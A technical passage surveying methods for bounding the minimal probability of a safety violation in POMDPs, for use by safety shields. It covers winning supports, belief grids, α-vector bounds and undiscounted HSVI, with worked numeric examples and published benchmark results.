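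Winning supports offer a way out. The bound below is derived here from their definition. Let W be a winning support, and let b(W) be the total probability that the belief b assigns to states in W. Some policy avoids Bad with probability one from every state in W. Suppose the agent follows this policy from b:

- With probability b(W), the true state lies in W and no violation follows.
- With probability 1 − b(W), it lies elsewhere. Count all these runs as lost.

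It follows that R*(b) ≤ 1 − b(W).

The agent must act as if the state were known to be in W. If it later receives an observation that would have been impossible from W, it can do anything from then on, because the bound already counts such runs as failures.

Each winning support gives a valid bound, and the one with the highest probability gives the tightest. The union of two winning supports is not always winning. In the crossing example, "hazard left" is winning because the agent can cross on the right, and "hazard right" is winning because it can cross on the left, but no policy is safe for both. The bound is therefore the probability of the less likely side, the same as for crossing immediately. After fifty more readings for one side than for the other, the bound is below 10^−30.

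*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published argument, another proof that a finite-memory policy is enough whenever the minimal risk is strictly below the threshold. The proof uses the beliefs from which zero risk is achievable. A run that avoids Bad forever reaches one of these beliefs with probability one. The agent can therefore follow the original policy for up to d steps, switch to a zero-risk policy when it reaches such a belief, and act arbitrarily if it has not reached one by then. The added risk from acting arbitrarily shrinks to zero as d grows.

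This proof gives each belief at the tree's frontier a value of zero if zero risk is achievable from it and one otherwise. The value 1 − b(W), where W is the winning support with the most probability under b, is never larger, and it is close to zero when b is almost entirely inside W. With this value at the frontier, the upper bound at the root therefore also falls to R*(b) as h grows, even in tasks that never end.

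An example from Chakraborty and colleagues illustrates the bound. A robot on a grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place. Three successful moves to the right bring it to a cell from which it can shuttle safely between two cells forever. It arrives after exactly three attempts with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Taking that cell as W, a three-step tree gives an upper bound of 0.271 on the minimal risk. If every frontier belief were instead assigned a value of one, the upper bound would be one at any horizon.

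Finding winning supports can take a lot of computation, but a designer can do it before deployment, and the shield of Carr and colleagues already requires them. A threshold rule could then get its frontier values from the same table of sets.

### Synthesising a policy up to a horizon

A shield looks ahead from the current belief. A designer can also use a bounded horizon to construct a complete policy in advance, which may then serve as a fallback. *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives* (Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki, 2018) constructs such a policy for robots that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The probability of the goal must be high enough in the final belief, and the probability of an unsafe state must stay below a limit in every belief along the way.

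Their algorithm avoids building the whole tree. It works as follows:

1. Write the belief updates, the safety limit and the goal as one logical formula for a horizon of k steps.
2. Ask an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, for a single sequence of actions and observations that satisfies the formula.
3. Go back through this sequence from its last step. At each step, take every other observation that could have occurred and search for a policy from the resulting belief.
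4. If one of these searches fails, rule out the responsible beginning of the sequence and ask for another. If no sequence is left, increase k, up to a fixed limit.

Once a candidate sequence fixes the actions, only observations cause branching, so the number of solver calls is of order I · |O|^h instead of (|A||O|)^h, where I is the number of rounds between proposing a sequence and completing it.

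Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated kitchen with 24 cells, in which a robot had to pass hidden obstacles and pick up a cup within 20 steps. An exhaustive search would have had to check about 10^21 possible sequences, while the algorithm checked around 120 in the largest test. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles, because the finished policy needs a branch for every possible observation. The method therefore saves work when there are many actions to choose between, but they expect it to perform poorly when there are many possible observations.

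Their safety requirement also differs from the threshold rule. In one of their examples, a robot can pick up a cup with its left or right hand, and each attempt has a 0.1 chance of a collision. The left hand succeeds slightly more often, but an unfavourable reading after using it leaves the belief split 0.28 to 0.72 between the two outcomes, which breaks a limit of 0.2 on collisions. Wang and colleagues therefore choose the right hand, whereas a rule that averages over readings would allow both.

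When violations are visible, checking every branch against a limit below one forbids every policy with a positive chance of a violation, because seeing a violation produces a belief that gives Bad probability one. No policy would qualify in the crossing example. Checking every branch suits hidden violations, where the belief can assign Bad a probability between zero and one.

Later work by Chakraborty and colleagues drops the fixed horizon and looks for a finite-memory controller that stays safe forever with a probability above a threshold. A sampling-based planner suggests actions, a learning algorithm generalises them into a small controller, and a model checker computes the exact probability that the controller stays safe. If this probability is too low, the method uses the dangerous runs to find where the controller departs from the planner, then learns the controller again. The search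 may fail or never end, but any controller it returns has a proved probability of staying safe, even if the planner's suggestions were unreliable.

Chakraborty and colleagues also describe an earlier method that is closer to a shield. It learns a controller that permits several actions at a time, for goals the agent must reach within a fixed number of steps. They say the method requires an exponentially larger set of actions, and they know of no implementation.

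### Looking ahead during the run

A shield that computes its trees online only has to handle situations that arise. Könighofer and colleagues built one for agents that see the full state. While the agent carries out one task, the shield models the next few steps for each task the agent could choose next, and computes the risk of each. When another agent reveals its choice, the shield can update the risks and reuse much of its earlier calculation.

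They tested it in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. They timed 200 computations per setting, and each took less than one second at horizons up to 17. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and near 30 some took minutes. With a horizon of 15, their simplest learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. They report that computing an earlier shield for a similar game in advance, with a horizon of ten, took about six hours.

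The authors give no limit on the worst-case computation time and recommend the method only where the agent can wait for an answer. They also advise a horizon longer than the number of steps between neighbouring decisions, so that the agent is less likely to end up with only dangerous options. They leave imperfect information to future work.

The same scheme also works for beliefs. After the agent acts and receives an observation, the shield keeps the matching branch of its tree, discards the others and adds a new level at the frontier. Updating the belief is fast, and most of the computation time goes into the tree. In experiments by Scarbro and Mangal, a shield that checks a single belief needed only microseconds per step.

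Ross and colleagues recommend combining fixed-depth search with values computed in advance, and note that the search is guaranteed to reduce the error in those values. The guarantee relies on discounting, which shrinks the error at every level. When risk is undiscounted, an error at the frontier is multiplied only by the probability that the run gets that far, so in a long task with rare accidents it may reach the root almost undiminished.

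The choice of frontier values also matters when the search runs out of time. A partial tree still gives a valid upper bound on risk if its unfinished branches are assigned upper bounds. Assigning them zeros instead makes actions look safer than a full search would whenever the search is interrupted.

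## What does a grid of beliefs establish?

A look-ahead tree keeps growing because most branches lead to new beliefs. A grid stops this growth by allowing only finitely many beliefs. Whenever an action would lead to a belief outside the grid, the method substitutes a mixture of nearby grid beliefs. The result is a finite MDP, which a program can solve without a step limit. If the agent minimizes risk in this MDP, the solution is a lower bound on the minimal risk in the original POMDP.

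The construction goes back to Lovejoy's 1991 paper *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, which uses a finite grid of beliefs to bound the value of a POMDP from above and below.

### From beliefs to a finite MDP

The designer first chooses a finite set of grid beliefs g_1, g_2 and so on. The set must include every belief that is certain of one state, so that every possible belief is a weighted average of grid beliefs. A program then builds the MDP as follows:

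1. For each grid belief g, action a and observation o, compute the updated belief b'.
2. Write b' as a weighted average of nearby grid beliefs, b' = Σ_i w_i · g_i, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one.
3. Treat the weights as transition probabilities. After action a and observation o, the process moves to g_i with probability w_i.

The minimal probability of reaching Bad in this MDP is the smallest solution of

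L(g) = min_a Σ_o P(o | g, a) · Σ_i w_i · L(g_i),

with L equal to one where a violation is certain.

In the crossing example, a belief is a single number, the probability of "hazard left". Take the grid {0, 0.5, 1}. At 0 and 1 the agent knows where the hazard is and crosses without risk, so L is zero there. At 0.5 it looks. If it reads "left", its belief becomes 0.8, which is not on the grid but equals 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 · 1. The case of a "right" reading is symmetric. So the agent survives the look with probability 0.98, and then returns to 0.5 with probability 0.4 or becomes certain with probability 0.6:

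L(0.5) = 0.02 + 0.98 · 0.4 · L(0.5).

The solution is 0.02 / 0.608, or about 0.033. The true minimal risk is 0.106.

With quarter steps, the grid is {0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1}. The belief 0.8 is now a mixture of 0.75 (weight 0.8) and 1 (weight 0.2). Let x be the value at 0.5 and y the value at 0.75, which by symmetry is also the value at 0.25. The equations are

x = 0.02 + 0.784 · y and y = 0.02 + 0.294 · y + 0.245 · x,

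which give x ≈ 0.058 and y ≈ 0.048. The bound has improved but is still little more than half the true value.

A program can solve the grid MDP before deployment. During the run, the shield updates the agent's exact belief, computes the possible next beliefs for each action and averages the stored values of their neighbours on the grid.

### Freudenthal triangulation

With more than two states, the shield needs a systematic way to find neighbours and weights. The usual grid of resolution η contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/η. Freudenthal triangulation divides the space between these points into small simplices (triangles for three states, tetrahedra for four). A belief's neighbours are the corners of the simplex that contains it.

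The calculation is easiest in coordinates where a belief's k-th entry is η times the total probability of state k and all later states. For example, with η = 4 the belief (0.45, 0.35, 0.2) becomes (4, 2.2, 0.8). JuliaHub's *Concepts*, a documentation page for a triangulation package, describes the grid points in these coordinates as whole-number vectors whose entries start at η and never increase.

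Now round every entry down, which gives (4, 2, 0) and leaves the fractions 0, 0.2 and 0.8. This is the first neighbour. To get the others, add one to the entry with the largest fraction, then to the entry with the next largest, and so on. The neighbours here are (4, 2, 0), (4, 2, 1) and (4, 3, 1). Their weights are the gaps between one, the sorted fractions and zero: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and 0.2. Translated back into beliefs, the mixture is

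0.2 · (0.5, 0.5, 0) + 0.6 · (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) + 0.2 · (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) = (0.45, 0.35, 0.2).

A belief over n states thus has at most n neighbours, however many points the grid contains. The difficulty is the number of points, which is the binomial coefficient C(η + n − 1, n − 1) for n states and resolution η. With ten states, the grid has 715 points at η = 4 and 293,930 at η = 12.

Even η = 12 is coarse for a shield, which often has to evaluate small probabilities. If a robot is 99.9% sure of its position, its belief lies between certainty and the next grid point, where the doubt is 1/12, or about 8%. The grid approximates this belief as a 98.8% chance of being certain and a 1.2% chance of being about 8% in doubt.

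### Why the grid value is too low

The risk of a fixed policy is linear in the belief, because it is the average Σ_s b(s) · ρ(s) already used for fallback policies. The minimal risk is the smallest of these averages over all policies, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. So if b is the weighted average Σ_i w_i · g_i, then

R*(b) ≥ Σ_i w_i · R*(g_i).

The average on the right cannot be higher than the risk on the left, because it uses the safest policy for each g_i, while the left side uses a single policy for the whole mixture.

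The grid makes this substitution after every observation, and the substitution never raises the result. By induction, the value of the grid MDP over t steps never exceeds the true minimal t-step risk R_t. Letting t grow gives L(g) ≤ R*(g). Yu and Bertsekas (2012), in *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost*, state the underlying inequality for general costs and credit it to Zhou and Hansen. Their comparison over a fixed number of steps also holds without discounting, as a shield requires.

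Yu and Bertsekas explain the error through an "optimistic" controller that receives information the real agent lacks. In the crossing example, it is as if a helper drew one of the neighbouring grid beliefs at random after each look, using the weights, and told the agent which one applies. On the grid {0, 0.5, 1}, an agent that reads "left" then has a 60% chance of learning that the hazard really is on the left. It crosses only when it is certain, so all its risk comes from looking, and it needs only about 1.6 looks on average.

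In the extreme case, the grid contains only the certain beliefs. The helper then reveals the state after every action, which gives the QMDP bound, 0.02 for the first look. Yu and Bertsekas also propose a scheme that interpolates the current belief before the action instead of the new belief after it. With only certain beliefs in the grid, the helper reveals the previous state instead of the current one, and they report that this gives a better bound than QMDP. The two bounds are the same in the crossing example because the hazard never moves.

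Since the grid value is a lower bound, a shield that relies on it alone can permit actions whose risk exceeds δ. With δ = 0.05, a shield using the grid {0, 0.5, 1} permits the first look because its grid value of 0.033 is below the threshold, although no policy can get the risk below 0.106. With steps of one quarter, the shield would block it. With δ = 0.1, even steps of one eighth are too coarse, because they give a grid value of 0.079. If the grid value of an action exceeds δ, so does its true risk, so the shield never blocks an action whose true risk is within δ.

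The same grid gives an upper bound when an adversary who wants to reach Bad chooses the policy. The adversary's best probability is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so the helper's information raises it. Bork and colleagues prove this case and note that the bounds swap for minimisation. The adversarial bound can also justify allowing an action. If it is at most δ after the action, the agent can do anything afterwards without exceeding the threshold, though few models meet this condition.

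The term "upper bound" is easy to misread here because planning research usually maximises rewards, whereas a shield limits risk. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) describes the interpolated grid value as an upper bound, as does JuliaHub's *BeliefGridValueIteration*, the documentation of a solver based on Lovejoy's paper. If the only reward is −1 for a violation, the value is minus the risk, so an upper bound on the value is a lower bound on the risk. A developer who mistook it for a cautious estimate of risk would build a shield that could underestimate the risk and allow unsafe actions.

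### The choice of points

The position of the grid points can matter more than their number. The table gives the bound at belief 0.5 in the crossing example for evenly spaced grids and for grids that follow the ladder of leads.

| Grid | Points | Lower bound at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1/2 | 3 | 0.033 |
| Steps of 1/4 | 5 | 0.058 |
| Steps of 1/8 | 9 | 0.079 |
| Leads up to one, plus 0 and 1 | 5 | 0.072 |
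| Leads up to two, plus 0 and 1 | 7 | 0.104 |
| Leads up to three, plus 0 and 1 | 9 | 0.106 |

The last grid is exact because it contains every belief that the safest policy can reach, so no interpolation is needed. An evenly spaced grid would need a resolution of 2,210 to contain the same beliefs. In most models nobody knows in advance which beliefs to include, so a program has to find them by exploration.

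### Rounding to the nearest point

It would be simpler to replace each belief with the nearest grid belief. This bounds the risk from neither side, as two beliefs in the crossing example show. Suppose that the grid is {0, 0.5, 1} and that the values stored at its points are the exact minimal risks:

- Belief 0.8 rounds to 1, where the risk is zero. The true minimal risk is 0.088, so rounding gives a value that is too low.
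- Belief 0.7 rounds to 0.5, where the risk is 0.106. From 0.7, the agent could look until "left" leads by two readings or "right" leads by three, and then cross on the other side. The risk of this policy is 0.096, so rounding gives a value that is too high.

An error term can correct for the rounding. A policy's risk at a belief is an average of numbers between zero and one, so rounding b to g changes it by at most half the sum of the absolute differences |b(s) − g(s)|. The minimal risk also changes by at most this amount. A program can therefore subtract this amount at every rounding to get a lower bound, or add it to get an upper bound.

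The correction is usually too large to be useful. With two states and a grid spacing of 0.25, rounding once can shift the risk by 0.125, which is more than a threshold of 0.11. These errors also add up over the steps of a run. Interpolation gives a lower bound without a correction because its errors all have the same sign.

### Refining the grid where it matters

Bork and colleagues avoid building the whole grid. In their models each state has one fixed observation, so the agent's belief only covers states that share the latest observation. The method can use a separate grid for each observation, and it creates a grid point only when the exploration reaches it. It then improves the approximation in rounds:

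1. Start with a coarse resolution for every observation, three by default.
2. Explore from the initial belief, replacing each new belief with its neighbours. Stop at beliefs where the known upper and lower bounds are already close, or which a nearly optimal policy from the previous round would not reach, and insert a cut-off value there.
3. Solve the resulting finite MDP. If the bound settles the question, stop.
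4. Otherwise, score each observation by how far its beliefs lie from their neighbours. Double the resolution for observations with poor scores, recompute the affected transitions and repeat.

Doubling is sensible because it keeps all the old grid points. The loop stops when an upper bound on the adversary's probability falls to the threshold. A shield would instead use lower bounds as cut-off values and stop when the bound on an action's risk exceeds δ.

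The tests had a 32 GB memory limit. The table shows results for the standard triangulation, with up to 30 minutes for the refinement loop. "Max" means the policy tries to reach the target and the grid gives an upper bound. "Min" is the case a shield needs, where the grid gives a lower bound.

| Model | Exact value | Grid, η = 4 | Grid, η = 12 | Refinement loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nrp-8, max | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
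| Crypt-4, max | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Crypt-4, min | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Crypt-6, min | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuel-08, max | at least 0.45 | 0.76 | out of memory | 0.58 |

The two "min" rows show that a grid-only shield could underestimate risk. If reaching the target in Crypt-4 were a violation, such a shield with η = 4 would estimate the minimal risk as zero when it is one in three. In Crypt-6, the lower bound was still zero with η = 12, even though the grid had about two million states and took over two and a half minutes to solve.

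That model has only about 20,000 reachable beliefs, and solving its belief MDP directly gave the exact answer in under seven seconds. Nrp-8 has 52 reachable beliefs, while its grid MDP at η = 12 has 965 states. Before building a grid, a designer should therefore check whether the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. Bork and colleagues found this to be true of every benchmark they took from earlier work on the model checker PRISM.

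Part of the difference between models probably comes from divisibility. A grid with η = 12 contains beliefs that spread probability evenly over three states, but none that spread it evenly over five or eight. Bork and colleagues also tested a dynamic triangulation, which gives each belief the resolution, up to a limit, that needs the fewest neighbours. It lowered the bound for Nrp-8 at η = 12 from 0.22 to the exact value of 0.12. For Crypt-6 at η = 12 it left the lower bound at zero, so divisibility isn't the whole explanation, but the refinement loop with dynamic triangulation reached the exact value of 0.2.

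Results varied on models with infinitely many reachable beliefs. In Refuel-08, a robot that cannot see its own position has to reach a target on limited energy. A separate one-minute exploration of the belief MDP, without a grid, showed that the robot's best probability of success is at least 0.45. The standard refinement loop lowered the upper bound to 0.58 and the dynamic version lowered it to 0.48 before each ran out of memory. A model's size predicted its difficulty poorly. Most of the computing effort went into storing beliefs and finding neighbours, and solving the finite MDP was comparatively quick.

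### A policy from the grid

The earlier PRISM method comes from *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2017). It uses one evenly spaced grid, which takes much more computation. For Nrp-8 with η = 12, PRISM needed about 200,000 grid points, while Bork and colleagues needed 965 states. But the PRISM method also computes the second bound that a shield requires.

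After solving the grid, the program follows the real beliefs of the POMDP and at each one chooses the action that looks best under the grid values. This produces a finite-memory policy. The program then computes how well the policy performs in the original POMDP, where no helper gives information. The result is an upper bound on the minimal risk.

Norman and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a maze that sees only the walls around it. The aim is to minimise the expected number of moves to a target, so the grid again gives the lower bound. These are the results for a version with 14 states.

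| Resolution | Grid points | Lower bound from the grid | Upper bound from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 4.3846 | infinite |
| 3 | 74 | 4.8718 | 5.3077 |
| 4 | 150 | 4.8846 | 5.3077 |
| 5 | 283 | 5.0708 | 5.3077 |
| 6 | 501 | 5.3077 | 5.3077 |

At resolution 2 the policy sometimes never reaches the target, which makes its expected number of moves infinite. From resolution 3 onwards the policy is optimal, but proving this requires a grid of resolution 6.

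The same happens in the crossing example. On the grid {0, 0.5, 1}, acting on the stored values means looking when the lead is zero, one or two, and crossing when it is three. This is the safest policy, but the grid only helps to find it. The grid's estimate of its risk is 0.033, while evaluating the policy in the real model gives 0.106. Because the evaluated risk is below 0.11, a shield with δ = 0.11 can permit the first look and keep this policy as its fallback.

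Norman and colleagues cannot give a limit in advance on the gap between the two bounds, and they warn that raising the resolution by one can make the bounds worse. For example, the grids at resolutions 12 and 13 share only the beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state, so moving to the finer grid can remove a point that mattered for the bounds.

They also cite a guarantee that the grid values converge to the true probability as the resolution grows. For maximal probabilities, this guarantee fails in some POMDPs. If the upper bounds always converged, a program could combine them with the values of concrete policies to approximate the maximal probability of reaching a target to any precision, which Madani, Hanks and Condon proved impossible.

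For minimal risk, the grid's lower bound converges to the true value R* as the grid gets finer. Over any fixed number of steps h, the grid's value approaches the true minimal risk R_h, because R_h is continuous and only h rounds of interpolation can add errors. Without a step limit, the grid's value is at least as high as its h-step value and never exceeds R*. Since R_h rises to R* as h grows, the grid's lower bound must approach R* too. The convergence theorems of Yu and Bertsekas do not establish this result, because one requires discounting and the other requires the best long-run average cost to be the same from every belief, whereas minimal risk depends on the belief.

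The argument does not determine how fine the grid must be. According to Ho and colleagues, PRISM's method does not scale to larger POMDPs and its bounds are loose in practice, but it was the only earlier method they knew of with two-sided bounds and a convergence guarantee. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes PRISM as still using this approach. Storm, the model checker in which Bork and colleagues implemented their method, computes the two bounds separately. One comes from a grid with variable resolution, and the other comes from exploring real beliefs and using values from a concrete policy where exploration is cut off.

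A grid can also supply frontier values for look-ahead. In the crossing example, a two-step tree with frontier values of zero gives a lower bound of 0.040 for the first look. Values from the quarter-step grid raise the bound to 0.065, so a shield with δ = 0.05 correctly blocks the look after searching only two steps ahead. The shield can compute the grid values before deployment, so using them adds almost no computation during the run.

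## How do point-based methods bound the risk from both sides?

Point-based methods concentrate on the small part of the belief space that an agent with a sensible policy visits, whereas a grid spreads its points over the whole space. They explore beliefs that the agent could reach and keep two bounds on the minimal risk R*(b). The upper bound U(b) comes from the risks of concrete policies, and the lower bound L(b) comes from interpolation between explored beliefs.

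### Upper bounds from α-vectors

An α-vector lists the risk of one fixed policy from each hidden state. The policy's risk at belief b is the average of these entries under b. No policy has less than the minimal risk, so a set Γ of α-vectors gives the upper bound

U(b) = min_{α ∈ Γ} Σ_s b(s) · α(s).

The table lists five α-vectors for the crossing example. Each belief is the probability of "hazard left", and each lead counts only readings taken after the policy starts.

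| Policy | Risk if hazard is left | Risk if hazard is right | Risk at belief 0.5 | Risk at belief 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross right at once | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Look once, then cross | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Look until a lead of two, then cross | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Look until a lead of three, then cross | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| Look until "left" leads by two or "right" by four, then cross | 0.067 | 0.172 | 0.119 | 0.088 |

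The safest agent follows the last policy after a first "left" reading. This policy's bound is exact at a belief of 0.8, but the policy above it gives a tighter bound at 0.5. A good upper bound therefore needs several vectors, each for a different region of the belief space.

A program makes new vectors from old ones with an operation called a backup. At a chosen belief b, it does the following:

1. For each action a and observation o, compute the updated belief b' and find the vector α_o in Γ with the lowest risk there.
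2. Combine these vectors into α_a(s) = Σ_s' T(s, a, s') · Σ_o Z(o | s') · α_o(s'), where every vector has the value one in Bad.
3. Add the α_a with the lowest risk at b to Γ.

The new vector again describes a concrete policy, which takes action a and then follows the old policy chosen for the observation. The vector therefore gives an upper bound at every belief, including those the program has never visited.

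If Γ contains only the two vectors for crossing at once, a backup at 0.5 produces the vector for looking once, with risk 0.216. A backup at 0.8 then produces the vector (0.062, 0.385), which lowers the bound there from 0.2 to 0.127. It also lowers the bound at 0.7 from 0.216 to 0.159, although the program has done no backup there. After a matching backup at 0.2, another backup at 0.5 lowers the bound there to 0.144.

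For each action, an exact method would consider every way to assign an old vector to each observation, which gives |A| · |Γ|^|O| combinations in total. With three actions, two observations and ten vectors, there are 300 combinations, and a second round would have 270,000. A point-based method adds one vector per backup. It can also delete any vector that another vector matches or beats in every state. For example, it can delete the vector for looking once if the vector for a lead of two is available. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) notes that such vectors never contribute to the bound, even after further backups.

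During the run, the agent can choose the vector with the lowest risk after every observation and take that vector's action. Under this policy, the probability of a violation by any later time is at most the initial value of U. By an argument derived here, this bound holds because the average of U over the possible next beliefs is never higher than U at the current belief, and a violation raises U to one.

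### Lower bounds from explored beliefs

For the lower bound, the program stores pairs of a belief and a value. It starts with the beliefs that are certain of one state, whose values are the risks m(s) under full observability. A backup at b sets

L(b) = min_a Σ_o P(o | b, a) · L(b'),

and interpolates between stored beliefs when it needs L(b'). As on a grid, this never overestimates the minimal risk, because the minimal risk is concave.

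The best interpolation requires a linear program, because many mixtures of stored beliefs can produce the same b. The sawtooth bound takes less computation because it only considers mixtures of one stored belief with the certain beliefs. At belief 0.65, exact values at 0.5 and 0.8 give a lower bound of 0.097 by full interpolation and 0.074 by the sawtooth method. The sawtooth bound depends strongly on the values at the certain beliefs, which solvers usually take from the fast informed bound. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) proposes tighter values that can still be computed in reasonable time. These values are upper bounds on reward, so for a shield they would tighten the lower bound on risk.

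The two bounds swap roles when the aim is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal, as in most published solvers.

### Choosing where to search

Heuristic search value iteration, or HSVI, uses the two bounds to decide which beliefs to explore. Smith and Simmons presented it at a conference in 2004, and their paper, *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (posted online in 2012), reports speed-ups of more than 100 times over other methods on some benchmarks. HSVI explores in trials. In terms of risk, a trial works like this:

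1. At the current belief, choose the action with the lowest lower bound on risk.
2. Choose the observation for which the gap between the bounds, weighted by the observation's probability, is largest.
3. Move to the updated belief and repeat until the gap is small enough.
4. Return along the path and back up both bounds at each belief.

Choosing the action with the smallest lower bound on risk is useful whether or not the bound is accurate. If the action is as safe as the bound suggests, the trial improves a good policy. If it isn't, the trial raises the action's lower bound, so later trials can explore other actions.

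HSVI was designed for discounted problems, in which an event t steps away has weight γ^t for some γ below one. At depth t it tolerates a gap of ε/γ^t, which grows without limit as t increases, so every trial ends.

### Why discounting breaks the guarantee

A discounted solver bounds the discounted value, which can be far from the probability of reaching a goal. Ho and colleagues prove that the best discounted value is strictly below the maximal probability of reaching the goal if doing so takes more than one step. A goal reached with probability p after n steps may contribute only γ^n · p to the discounted value.

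They measured the effect with SARSOP, a widely used point-based solver for discounted problems. In their Grid-av 20 model, a robot on a 20-by-20 grid must reach a target without hitting any of five obstacles. It starts at an unknown position in one corner, and each move fails with probability 0.5. The maximum probability of success is about 0.782.

| Discount factor γ | SARSOP's interval |
|---|---|
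| 0.95 | [0.028, 0.049] |
| 0.99 | [0.332, 0.380] |
| 0.999 | [0.709, 0.721] |
| 0.99999 | [0.781, 0.782] |
| 1 − 10^−16 | [0, 1] |

At γ = 0.95, the interval is narrow but lies entirely below the true probability of success, so its lower end is a valid lower bound but its upper end is not a valid upper bound. If failing to reach the target counts as a violation, a shield that used this interval would compute a minimal risk of at least 0.951 and block almost every action, while the true minimal risk is about 0.218.

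A discount factor very close to one does not reliably solve the problem. In Refuel6, a smaller grid on which the robot must also manage its energy, the true probability is 0.672. SARSOP returned 0.63 for both bounds at γ = 0.999 and the nearly useless interval [0.20, 0.98] at γ = 0.99999. *Search and Explore* (2023) similarly reports that SARSOP typically fails to improve its initial α-vectors on models with many reachable beliefs and discount factors very close to one.

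The error is more dangerous if the designer discounts violations directly. In the crossing example with γ = 0.95, if a violation on the first action has full weight and the weight shrinks with each later step, the minimal risk is 0.093, down from 0.106 without discounting. A shield with δ = 0.1 that uses the discounted value would permit the first look, although no policy can keep the true risk below the threshold.

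Discounting can still help find a policy if another program evaluates that policy without discounting. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues use a planner with γ = 0.95 to suggest actions. They prove that the discounted value approaches the probability of staying safe as γ tends to one, but acknowledge that they did not measure the remaining error in their examples.

### HSVI without discounting

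HSVI-RP (RP for "reachability probabilities"), by Ho and colleagues, adapts HSVI to undiscounted problems. It maximises the probability of reaching a goal, so its α-vectors give lower bounds on this probability and its stored beliefs give upper bounds.

Simply setting γ to one would not work, because the tolerated gap would no longer grow with depth and a trial could loop through the same beliefs forever. The crossing example has such loops, because two opposite readings return the agent to its earlier belief. HSVI-RP makes four main changes.

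To guide its trials, the program considers all actions whose upper bounds are close to the best upper bound and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. It gives a similar bonus to rarely visited beliefs when choosing an observation. Within a trial, it avoids observations that lead back to a belief it has already sampled.

With graph merging, the program stores each belief only once, even if several histories lead to it, so an improvement at one belief helps every path that passes through it.

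A trial ends when it reaches a depth limit, initially 200 steps in the experiments, or when the gap between the bounds at the current belief is at most a small fraction of the gap at the start. If the bounds stop improving, the program raises the depth limit.

**Periodic value iteration.** After every ten trials, HSVI-RP recomputes the upper bounds on the whole graph, because backups along a path can't always lower them. Suppose the agent can move between two beliefs forever, and both have an upper bound of one. A backup at either belief uses the action that leads to the other, where the bound is also one, so neither bound falls. HSVI-RP therefore resets the values of the explored beliefs to their lower bounds, keeps the upper bounds at the frontier, and repeats the backups until the values stop rising. A loop that never reaches the goal then adds nothing to the upper bounds.

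The soundness lemma states that the maximal probability lies between the lower and upper bounds at every belief and every stage of the algorithm. A user can therefore stop the program at any time and still have a valid interval.

In the last of the four changes, the values rise towards the new upper bound from below, so stopping the iteration too early may give a result that is too low to be an upper bound. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) shows how large such errors can be. In a small fully observed model with a true probability of 0.75, the model checkers PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248, although the requested precision was one in a million. They had stopped because the values were changing very slowly. Iterating from zero and from one at the same time gave a correct answer but took about 300,000 iterations.

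The convergence theorem covers only the lower bound. If some optimal policy needs only finite memory, the lower bound approaches the maximal probability as the number of trials grows. This assumption seems stronger than necessary, because the probability of reaching the goal within d steps approaches the maximal probability as d grows even without it, and the proof shows that the program eventually explores every belief within any given depth.

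The theorem also requires every action to remain a candidate at every belief. In the experiments, Ho and colleagues considered only actions with an upper bound within 0.1 of the best, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested. The soundness lemma does not depend on this setting.

No similar theorem holds for the upper bound. Ho and colleagues note that in some models no finite exploration can bring it down to the true value, and they connect this to the undecidability of the problem. Their results include both such models and models where finite exploration is enough. The last column shows the upper bound from the grid method that Bork, Junges and colleagues published in 2020.

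| Model | HSVI-RP's interval | Time | Explored beliefs | Upper bound from the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-av 4 | [0.928, 0.928] | under 1 s | 194 | 0.984 |
| Refuel8 | [0.445, 0.446] | 20 s | 3,700 | 0.509 |
| Grid-av 20 | [0.782, 0.783] | 33 s | 12,000 | 1.0 |
| Drone 4-1 | [0.884, 0.957] | 2 h | 51,000 | 0.942 |
| Refuel20 | [0.328, 0.999] | 23 min | 32,000 | 0.999 |

On the first three models, the algorithm found a policy and proved that it was nearly optimal. On Refuel20, if failing to reach the goal is a violation, the minimal risk lies between 0.001 and 0.672. For almost every useful threshold, this interval is too wide to show whether the minimal risk is above or below it. Ho and colleagues suspect that large sets of loops keep the upper bounds high in the drone models. They report that value iteration and backups with many α-vectors take the most computation.

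### What changes when the agent only has to avoid Bad

HSVI-RP applies directly to the crossing example because every run there ends in a violation or a safe crossing. The minimal risk is therefore one minus the maximal probability of a safe crossing. In a task that can go on forever, such as a patrol, the agent may stay safe without ever reaching a goal, so the designer has to minimise the probability of reaching Bad. Loops then cause problems for the other bound. The rest of this analysis is derived here.

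The lower bound on risk causes no difficulty. It can start at zero, and backups raise it. It stays at zero in a harmless loop, which is correct because an agent that stays in the loop never reaches Bad. If the program explores all beliefs to ever greater depths, the bound rises to the minimal risk, as the risk within h steps does when h grows.

The upper bound can get stuck above the true risk. Suppose the agent can wait forever at belief b without any risk, but U(b) starts at one. Waiting leads back to b, so each backup computes the risk of waiting as U(b), and the bound stays at one.

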